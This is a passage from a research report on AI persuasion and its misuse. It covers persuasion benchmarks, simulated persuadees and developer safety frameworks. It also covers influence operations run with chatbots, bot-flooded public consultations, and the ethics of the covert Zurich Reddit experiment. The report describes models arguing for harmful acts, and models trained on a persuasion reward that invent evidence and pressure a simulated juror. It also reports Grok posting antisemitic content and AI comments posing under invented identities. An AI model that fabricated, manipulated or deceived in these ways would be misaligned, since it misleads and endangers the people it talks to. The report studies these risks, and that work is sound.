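The main weakness of APE is that it counts feeble attempts at persuasion the same as dangerous ones. GPT-4o-mini argued that hitting strangers with a wrench could be a "wake-up call" for society, which would convince very few people. Kowal and colleagues reply that even a low success rate matters when the subject is a serious crime, and that an argument that fails with one person may work on another. That is a good reason to count attempts, but the evaluator did no better than chance when the team had it rate their strength on a 100-point scale.

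The exact percentages are also uncertain. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the evaluator's labels matched the majority's 84 percent of the time overall and 77 percent on the harmful topics. When the team used other models as the evaluator and the simulated user, GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on harmful acts ranged from 56 to 74 percent. The rate was above half every time, so the main finding holds.

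The test also led a developer to act. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the team's summary, reports that the researchers showed Google their results and that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was soon more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts. The 30 percent figure given above for Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably comes from a later version, since a rate of 30 percent can't fall by 50 points. This case supports the fourth premise of the argument for demonstrations better than the Biden robocall does, because the researchers told the company about a specific fault, which it could fix without anyone having deceived the public.

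### Archived debates

OpenAI (2024) tested persuasion on old discussions from r/changemyview and published results in the o1 system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and risks. The model writes a reply to an old post, and human raters judge how persuasive its replies and the original human replies are. Nobody on the forum sees the model's replies.

The score is the probability that raters find a randomly chosen AI reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI treats this as a percentile, and it placed GPT-4o and its o1 models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. It found no model clearly above the 95th percentile, its threshold for superhuman persuasion. The 2022 version of ChatGPT reached the 38th percentile, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

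A high percentile can reflect a very small advantage. If raters gave every human reply 2 points out of 5 and every AI reply 3, the AI would reach the 100th percentile with mediocre arguments. Some of the human replies are careless, which was also a problem in the Reddit study.

The two studies' percentiles are not comparable, because the Zurich team compared the AI's success rate with those of individual commenters, while OpenAI compared single replies. A model at the 99th percentile on Reddit could therefore be as persuasive as one at the 80th to 90th percentile in OpenAI's test.

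The raters judge whether an argument seems persuasive, but the test doesn't record whether it changed anyone's view. A rater may admire an argument that would not have persuaded the original poster. The test is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can't show how many people each would persuade.

### Simulated persuadees

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. Researchers give it an opinion, have the model under test argue with it, and measure how far the opinion moves. They don't need to recruit human participants or risk harming them.

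Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used the method to compare ten models. In one experiment, each model tried to reverse a simulated voter's attitude. The researchers recorded the average shift and the share of conversations in which the attitude moved in the intended direction. In another, the models tried to manipulate a vote. Four of the ten models illustrate the range:

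| Model | Average shift in attitude | Attitude moved as intended | Vote manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

A model's rank on one task is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, shifted the attitude least often of the ten models but was the best at manipulating votes. Claude tied for first on attitudes and came seventh on votes.

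The success rates are also suspiciously high. Liu and colleagues think language models are easily persuaded because developers train them to please users. They retrained two small models on 9,566 records of human behaviour to make them resist persuasion. Against the same eight persuaders, the average shift fell by about 60 percent in the smaller model and about half in the larger one.

Retraining models to hold firm is a useful defence for AI systems that deal with other AI systems. However, the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of danger to people if a different listener can cut them by more than half. The retrained models aren't necessarily more like people either, since the researchers rewarded them for holding firm and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

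### Training a model to persuade

Simulated persuadees also let researchers study the effects of training a model to persuade, which can take thousands of conversations. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and gave the probability that it would convict. After three rounds, the prosecutor's reward was essentially the juror's final probability minus the initial one.

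The training raised the smallest model's average gain with a stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86, so the juror, who started at 0.10, finished at about 0.96. But the number of invented facts also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The models used other dishonest or coercive strategies more often too, and they fabricated more when the researchers had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

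The reward depended only on the juror's belief, so a false statement that persuaded the juror earned as much as a true one. But the false statements were not always deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the invented claims were true, the models mistook some for real evidence, and did so more often after more training.

Some of the tactics the models learned may work only on language models. For example, the models increasingly told the juror, in effect, to update its belief. A language model trained to follow instructions may well comply, but a human juror would probably find the demand odd. Fabrication may be another example, since it brought no advantage with human participants in *The Levers*, although the more persuasive models in that study were also less accurate.

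Wei and colleagues also looked for ways to make the models more honest. Training them to recognise fabrications did not reliably help. Combining a list of acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics worked best. A company that trains a chatbot to sell or negotiate could use all three, and the experiment suggests that it should not reward sales alone.

### Simulated networks

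Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a whole social media platform. They based 500 users on real respondents to an American election survey, giving each an age, income, religion, political party and so on. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user, controlled by GPT-4o-mini, could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

The E–I index measures how far users follow people from other political groups. It equals the number of follows between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. On the simulated platform it averaged −0.84, so the share of follows within groups was (1 + 0.84) / 2 = 92 percent. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and strongly partisan users were slightly more popular than others. The platform thus developed echo chambers and a small elite without an elaborate recommendation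 system.

The researchers then tested six changes to the platform. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced the echo chambers most, but the E–I index only moved to −0.74, so 87 percent of follows were still within groups. Showing suggested posts in chronological order spread followers much more evenly but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

This was an experiment in platform design. The researchers tracked who followed and reposted whom, but did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Someone could adapt the method to study influence operations by adding disguised AI accounts and seeing how far their posts spread. This would estimate how many people a campaign reaches, which tests of one-to-one conversations leave out. The estimate's accuracy would depend on whether simulated users share posts as real people do, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge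 that such simulations are hard to check against reality. They present their findings as a starting point for further research.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

The most relevant evidence comes from r/changemyview itself. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from an archive of the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta. Eight language models then played the original poster and decided separately whether each reply had changed their view.

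Since half of the replies had won a delta, random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, was right 58.9 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues report this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

(0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest score, 0.079. Larooij and Törnberg used the same model for their simulated users. They got similar patterns when they repeated their main simulation with two other models, but this is weaker support than it seems. Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with one another much more than with people, so several models can easily make the same mistake.

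The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had succeeded. How gullible the public appears in such a test therefore depends partly on which model the researcher chooses to stand in for a person.

The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. A simulated poster would therefore be an unreliable judge of whether the false identities on Reddit made the AI more persuasive, because an invented trauma counsellor appeals to both emotion and credibility.

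Predicting whether a particular stranger will change their mind is hard, as Shen and colleagues' results also suggest, and people might not do it much better than a simulation. A simulation could still get averages right if its errors about individuals cancelled out.

Other studies suggest that the errors don't always cancel. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary simulated listener with one that tracks how its beliefs depend on one another. A naive persuader moved the ordinary listener towards its position, whereas the other moved slightly away. The choice of listener also changed which of the leading models looked most persuasive.

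A simulation can also make a persuasive model look harmless. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance against a perfectly rational bot when it had no information about the bot's knowledge or preferences. But in the experiment closest to real persuasion, o3 persuaded 66 percent of human targets, compared with 45 percent for human persuaders.

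Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They added news posts to the feeds of simulated Twitter users and compared the effect with that of an earlier experiment on people. News engagement rose in both, and by a similar amount relative to the news added. The match is only rough, because the human experiment measured news watching and the simulation counted actions such as likes and reposts. The largest effect in the simulation came from moving news to the top of the feed, which the human experiment had not tested.

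Li's simulated users also process all 40 posts in their feed at every step. Real people skip most of what they see, so the simulation largely leaves out the problem of getting their attention.

Researchers can trust a simulation more once they have checked it against people, as Li and colleagues did. They cannot make this check for incitement to violence or hatred, because it would require the experiment that the simulation is supposed to replace. Simulated persuadees are therefore least reliable for the topics where researchers need them most. Counting attempts at persuasion avoids this problem but does not show whether the attempts would succeed.

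### What developers and the EU require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, originally tracked persuasion as a risk. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

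OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in May 2026 with a second framework, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may address influence operations better than tests before release.

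In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold for abilities that could cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company kept the category in version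 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. In addition to simulations, it runs experiments with human participants that measure how often a model tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds, though it too calls the threshold exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026).

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This matters especially for manipulation, because a company can greatly influence its own score if it chooses how gullible the simulated persuadee is.

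Anthropic published an early study of AI persuasion in 2024, but it left persuasion out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. It has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers manipulation.

The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names the same four risks as OpenAI's newer framework. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess each risk, using model evaluations among other evidence, and to keep monitoring after release. The code does not prescribe a persuasion test, so a developer could choose any of the methods described here or an experiment with volunteers. OpenAI's preference for monitoring fits the commitment to monitor after release better than the commitment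 to assess each risk.

OpenAI has a point about influence operations, since their success depends on accounts, audiences and persistence, which a test of the model alone can't measure. But monitoring works only if the company can see how people use the model, and it mostly can't once they have downloaded their own copies. For a downloadable model, testing before release is the developer's last chance to find out which positions the model will generate arguments for and to change its behavior.

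## What is known of real misuse in elections and hate campaigns

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on the misuse they find, so there is now a public record of how propagandists use AI. If propagandists are already using it to deceive the public, researchers don't have to deceive people themselves to demonstrate that it can be done.

### How investigators find influence operations

People who run influence operations often plan them in conversation with a chatbot, and the company behind the chatbot can detect this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company may therefore catch an operation while its operators are still building it, whereas a social media site usually sees it only after the posts are circulating. Investigators then search the web for posts that match what the model wrote. Some operators make the investigation easier by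 revealing who they are. For example, a group in Iran hid its location to get access to Claude, but repeatedly told the model which institutions the group's members worked for.

AI companies also get leads from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip about one in Kenya. Google's researchers combine evidence from Gemini with what its security firm, Mandiant, learns from investigating attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models. This refers to attackers in general, including hackers, and heavy use of the models doesn't prove that they influence anyone.

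OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, to judge an operation's reach. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories mean that the material has spread to more platforms and larger audiences. The scale does not measure whether people believe the material, so a false story that millions of people see and reject would rank above one that convinces a few hundred.

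The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI says Category Three requires some sign that material has reached real audiences. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in the same category because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

### What the operations made and whom they reached

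Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI published two reports in summer 2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. The table shows a range of these cases.

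| Operation | What the operators used AI to make | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and stories with pro-Russian talking points | FM broadcasts, and pickup by local news outlets | Four |
| Russian promotion of the Burke Institute | Social media posts and logos | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
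| One person in Bangladesh, supporting the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, audience unknown | Three |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real people | Two |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
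| One person in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50, written to look spontaneous | None outside the network itself | One |
| Chinese campaigns about US technology | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |

The operation with the widest reach used Radio Lengo Songo, a station that already had listeners, so AI saved its operators labour but was not the source of their audience. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Russian state media, where individual staff members used Claude to write far more copy than they could have alone. The output that investigators could match to published material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast on air.

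AI often did only a small part of the work. The operators promoting the Burke Institute used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts. The institute's website looked respectable because someone had filled it with other people's research. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies. Some had the wrong author's name, including a piece on migration policy credited to a professor of food science. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), found that people who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

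Several operations concerned elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. The Kenyan operator pushed stories that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. In Malaysia, the Turkish company's platform used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 constituencies, exploiting divisions over race, religion and royalty.

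The Malaysian case also shows why view counts are poor evidence. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and a company that sells influence has a reason to make its product look effective. The operators could also choose how many artificial views to give an account, and in one request they asked for a million for the prime minister's.

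The operation most similar to the Reddit study targeted Iranians. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his writing style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts under his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise this. The operators also analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

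Anthropic put this operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, but the scale is a poor measure of the danger because private conversations don't spread from one platform to another. Yet experiments suggest that AI is most persuasive in conversation. The impersonation also put people at risk whether or not it persuaded them, since they were discussing politics inside Iran with someone they wrongly thought they knew.

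In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, these cases are observed use, so there is little need for further demonstrations that such misuse is plausible. Propagandists already run AI accounts with invented lives and have used AI to talk to people who think they are talking to a human. But nobody checked what the activist's contacts believed afterwards, so that case provides no evidence on how well the method works.

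### The 2026 US midterm elections

The best-documented use of conversational AI in the 2026 midterms was by the campaigns themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using chatbots to exchange texts with voters. The campaigns gave the chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage people. A chatbot could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and in some cases trying to change their minds.

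Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was one candidate who used them, even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. His decision suggests that campaigns may adopt the technology even when they dislike it, because it lets them talk to more voters than their staff and volunteers can.

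Texting voters with a chatbot is not necessarily misuse. It is persuasion, in the sense used here, if the voter knows that a machine is writing and its claims are accurate. It becomes manipulation if the chatbot poses as a volunteer or makes things up. Campaigns could use much the same software for persuasion or manipulation.

That year, the operators of one of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI found posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They got almost no response. OpenAI acknowledges that they were exploiting concerns people already had, and some of their posts linked to legitimate news stories. The company needs data centres, so it has an interest in associating their critics with Beijing. Its evidence about these accounts doesn't show that opposition to data centres in general is foreign or fake.

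None of this shows whether AI changed the result of any race. Campaigns choose whom to text, and the people who reply are probably more interested in politics than those who ignore the message. To measure the effect on votes, a campaign would have to text a random part of its list and compare that group's turnout or voting intentions with those of the rest.

### Fake opinions in public consultations

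Someone who wants to influence a government can try to mislead officials about what voters think instead of persuading the voters themselves. In late 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the consultation received 118,756 responses, of which 90,835 came from bots. Officials spotted them because the data did not fit the order in which a person filling in the form would have seen the questions. Many were duplicates, sent in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

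A study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, examined bot interference in the UK consultation on disposable vapes. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes it as the first peer-reviewed research to document large-scale bot interference in an official public health consultation. Almost all the bots opposed restrictions on the vapes. They would have made it appear that 81.3 percent of respondents opposed the restrictions. Without them, 79.6 percent were in favour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

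The evidence for the Guardian's description of the culprits as AI bots is weak. The government refers only to "automated programmes", and the study does not identify the technology used. Every fake response consisted of ticked boxes with no written comments, which a simple script could produce. Maani and Gilmore also could not establish who sent the responses. They had to rely on the health department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data needed to check it.

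The department said its controls had "worked effectively", and the government went ahead with the ban. But the controls caught bots that had filled in the form in an impossible way. Responses from any bots that filled it in properly would be among the 27,921 that officials accepted as genuine.

The evidence of AI use is much better for a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice". Customers who scanned a code on the poster reached an online tool that asked multiple-choice questions and then offered to write a first-person statement for them to send to the European Commission. People in the Netherlands used the tool more than 700 times.

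The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Pointer ran about 65,000 of the responses through software that detects AI writing. DutchNews reports that about 30 percent appeared to be AI-written. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), an account by a French campaign group, puts the figure at 35 percent. Such software can't distinguish a company's arguments from a citizen's own arguments tidied up by a chatbot, but the campaign group says the investigation traced most of the AI-written responses to the Philip Morris tool.

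Philip Morris said it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and had not steered the responses. That is hard to believe, because only one of the eleven considerations that users could select as important to them favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool also added arguments against regulation that the user had not chosen.

Unlike the British bots, these senders were real people who decided to respond, and many presumably did oppose the rules. But the company deceptively made its campaign look like thousands of separate citizens writing in their own words. The added arguments also misrepresented the users.

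Consultations are attractive targets because officials have promised to consider what people send, so a fake response doesn't have to compete for attention the way a fake social media account does. The UAE operation in Anthropic's report exploited a similar opening when its operator used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, supposedly from independent witnesses.

### Hateful uses

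Most of the hateful material in the companies' reports comes from operators who work for states or support them. One of the Iranian groups that Anthropic banned produced content against the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes. A Chinese network used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, including the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". In both cases hatred was one of many propaganda themes.

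Extremist groups are harder to observe, because they can use downloaded models and share the results in closed channels. The companies' reports therefore can't show how much they use AI. Groups that already have members willing to write abuse may gain less from AI than a foreign government that needs fluent English.

Hateful campaigns can do harm without persuading anybody. The operators of another Chinese network asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. The model refused to write personal attacks. Such comments are meant to wear down the person who receives them, and their effect on other readers hardly matters. Counts of views and shares don't measure this harm, because a threatening message can do harm even if only its target reads it.

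A chatbot can also produce hateful material with no campaign behind it. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said an update had made the bot echo users' extremist posts.

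Grok already had an audience because people on X were asking it questions in public, which makes it an important exception to the pattern of fake accounts that few people read. Its case also suggests that a company that controls a popular chatbot can spread a conspiracy theory more easily than an outsider can, even by accident. But many people shared the July posts because the posts shocked them, so the attention doesn't show how many people were persuaded.

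### Why laboratory effects have not shown up in public life

In experiments, one conversation with an AI can move people's views by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Yet there is no good evidence that AI persuasion has decided an election. Tadepalli and Simon attribute this to the difficulty of reaching people and holding their attention.

The record of influence operations mostly supports them. The French agency couldn't make people read the thousands of articles it could publish in some 20 languages. Even in Kalla's experiment, where participants were paid to use the chatbot every week, 40 percent of those assigned to receive hidden arguments never encountered the subject.

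The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns can save with AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could thus persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, instead of 10,000. That difference could decide a close race, but AI lowers the cost per voter by only roughly a quarter to a half.

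The opposing view is that successful operations exist but nobody has detected them. As Maani told the Guardian, "what we can't catch, we don't know about". There are several reasons to take this view seriously.

AI companies see only what people do with their own models, and according to OpenAI, a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own machines. A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI judged large and well resourced.

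The operators who get caught may also be unusually careless. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. The Bangladeshi operator named his software "fake_news_3.py". More careful operators leave fewer clues, and language models now make translation mistakes easier to avoid.

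Engagement figures are low partly because the companies succeeded in stopping operations early. Anthropic disrupted several before they had built an audience, so their failure to attract readers is weak evidence of how they would have done otherwise. But Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so its typical case may be even less impressive. For both reasons, the published operations are not a representative sample for estimating how often AI propaganda succeeds.

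Poor detection is a less convincing explanation for public campaigns with very large audiences. Posts or videos meant to sway millions of people have to be visible to millions, including journalists and the people under attack, so someone would probably notice them, even if they couldn't prove who was responsible. But if operators impersonated a few thousand voters' friends in direct messages, as happened to the Iranian activist's contacts, they might leave no public trace.

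Small effects on voting would not show up in polls. If a campaign persuaded 1 voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 1 percentage point, enough to reverse a close result. But a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points for each candidate's share, so pollsters could not detect the change, let alone trace it to AI. The lack of visible effects is therefore strong evidence against claims that AI is transforming public opinion, but only weak evidence against the possibility that it has changed the result of a close local race.

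The difficulty of reaching people better explains what investigators have found so far. That difficulty may not last, since a campaign with a list of phone numbers can already start conversations with voters directly, and people increasingly bring their own questions to chatbots.

Platforms could help establish whether influence operations change people's views without creating any fake accounts. When they remove an operation, they have records of who saw its posts. They could survey those users and similar users who had not seen the posts, and compare their views. The two groups might differ in other ways, so the comparison would be less reliable than a randomised experiment. But it would measure the effect of real propaganda on its intended audience, and the users who had seen the posts would learn that someone had tried to deceive them.

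## Whether experimenting on people without consent can be justified

The duty to obtain consent arose from cases far worse than the Reddit study. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, a critique of that study, Trott traces the duty from the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials over Nazi experiments on prisoners, to the Belmont Report of 1978, which followed the outcry over the Tuskegee study. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers followed Black men with syphilis for more than 40 years and left them untreated even after a treatment existed. The Belmont Report ties consent to respect for persons, which means letting people choose "what shall or shall not happen to them". Modern rules still allow exceptions, and the Zurich team in effect claimed that its study deserved one.

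### When researchers may do without consent

Under 45 CFR 46.116, a US federal regulation, an institutional review board (the committee that reviews research on people at an American institution) may waive consent if it finds and documents five things. In the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, they are roughly these:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the people in it.
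2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses information that identifies people, the researchers could not practicably use it in any other form.
4. The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

A board that makes the same findings can alter consent instead of waiving it, so that researchers still ask people to take part but leave out some of what they would normally explain. A separate exemption covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to join. It allows deception only if people have agreed in advance to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it, much as Shen and colleagues' participants did before talking with a secretly motivated AI.

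These regulations apply to research that a US federal department conducts or supports, so they did not bind the Zurich team. They bar researchers from starting a study that needs a waiver until their board approves it. The University of Zurich committee's advice was not binding, which left more of the decision to the researchers.

The bioethicist Samia Hurst gave a similar list of conditions in her interview with Horizons. The risk must be low, there must be no other scientific way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the loss of consent. Researchers must tell people about the study as soon as possible afterwards, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst also requires permission from whoever has authority in the community. That rule was meant for rural communities, but she applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration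 first, and to Reddit, where they would ask the moderators.

### Applying the conditions to the Reddit study

The regulations define minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The researchers have a reasonable case that their experiment met this standard. Members of r/changemyview ask strangers to attack their opinions, and strangers on Reddit are sometimes rude or lie about themselves. Tom Bartlett of The Atlantic read dozens of the AI comments and thought most of them seemed reasonable.

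Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in their everyday lives. But some people do share them on Reddit, so this reason doesn't fully support her conclusion. A better reason is that an abuse survivor may rely on what a supposed trauma therapist tells them, and a language model has no clinical training or experience.

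Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen these personas even if she had reviewed the plan. But the team had good reason to foresee them because, according to Trott, its instructions told the models not to lie about "facts and real events", then allowed them to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

Whether the study needed a waiver of consent depends on how one describes the research. If the research is "a secret experiment", then every such experiment would meet the condition that it could not be done with consent. The condition can exclude a study only if it is applied to the question the researchers want to answer. Studies with volunteers could have answered most of this team's questions, but not how people on a real forum respond when they suspect nothing. Even for that question, something like altered consent was possible. The forum could have announced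 that researchers would run an experiment over the coming months and offered a way to opt out, without mentioning AI.

The profiles are harder to defend, because the team needed them only to test profiling, and volunteers can supply that information themselves.

The condition about rights must refer to rights other than consent, because otherwise no waiver of consent could meet it. Members had other protections under the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI, and Reddit's chief legal officer said the study also violated the site's user agreement. People who posted there could reasonably expect researchers to respect those rules.

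The researchers did better on debriefing, since they planned to disclose the study and asked to tell the forum. But their first message to the moderators already included a link to a draft of the results, so they had analysed people's reactions before anyone could withdraw. A general announcement also misses members who have left. The CMV Mod Team's published list named only the 13 accounts that were still active, so someone who had argued with one of the others could not find that account on it. Private messages to the people who started the discussions would have worked better.

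The study fails Hurst's condition about the community. The moderators say they would have refused permission. That may be why the researchers didn't ask, but it doesn't excuse them. A reader commented under Retraction Watch's report that "They will say no" is "never an acceptable reason" for failing to obtain consent. Moderators can't consent on behalf of millions of members, but if asked, they could have objected to the personas and the profiling before anyone encountered them.

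### The researchers' arguments

The researchers thought the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Trott agrees that AI persuasion is an important problem but points out that the researchers never set out the study's benefits or explained why those benefits were worth the harm. One way to judge the benefits is to ask whether different results would have changed what anyone did. The team's draft called for better detection, verification and transparency. These measures would have been sensible even if the AI had only matched human commenters, because AI writes comments much more cheaply. Only a finding that AI hardly persuades anyone would have weakened the case for them, and earlier experiments had made that unlikely.

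Trott also argues that the team did what it feared others would do. If AI persuasion on the internet is harmful, why assume that this instance was harmless? The researchers could answer that a dozen comments a day on a debate forum is far smaller than a campaign to swing an election, and that persuasion on that scale may be harmless. That is a fair answer about the effect on public opinion, but it doesn't justify the deception, because a person who confides in an invented rape survivor is equally deceived whether the network has 34 accounts or 34,000.

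The researchers also argued that disclosure would have spoiled the result, writing in a comment quoted by The Atlantic that an "unaware setting was necessary". Trott concedes that a realistic version would be very difficult to run with informed consent, but replies that this does not make the experiment worth running. Researchers already accept that some realistic experiments should not be run. Few, for example, would secretly incite strangers to hatred.

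The argument also doesn't justify everything the team did. It is a reason to keep the forum's members unaware, but the team could have told the moderators and Reddit about the experiment without affecting anyone's response to a comment. Researchers can also sometimes get consent without telling people that they are talking to a machine. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders, everyone gave informed consent without learning whether their partner was human.

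Secret experiments also reduce the trust they depend on. Once the Zurich experiment became public, forum members had reason to suspect any persuasive stranger, so the next team to study the forum will find people more guarded than before.

The researchers' third argument was that they had done little harm, because a person checked every comment before it appeared and none advocated harmful positions. But according to Trott, their preregistered plan allowed the check to happen "before or shortly after" publication, so people could have read a harmful comment before anyone removed it. Bartlett reports that AI commenters argued there was some merit in the conspiracy theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center. The review also did not protect people from the false identities that Jaidka and Ahmed counted, because the plan allowed invented personas.

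The team did not measure whether the comments harmed the people who read them. Most readers may well have come to little harm, and nobody seems to have documented a serious injury. But if one comment in 500 had badly upset someone, three or four people would have been affected, and the researchers would probably never have known.

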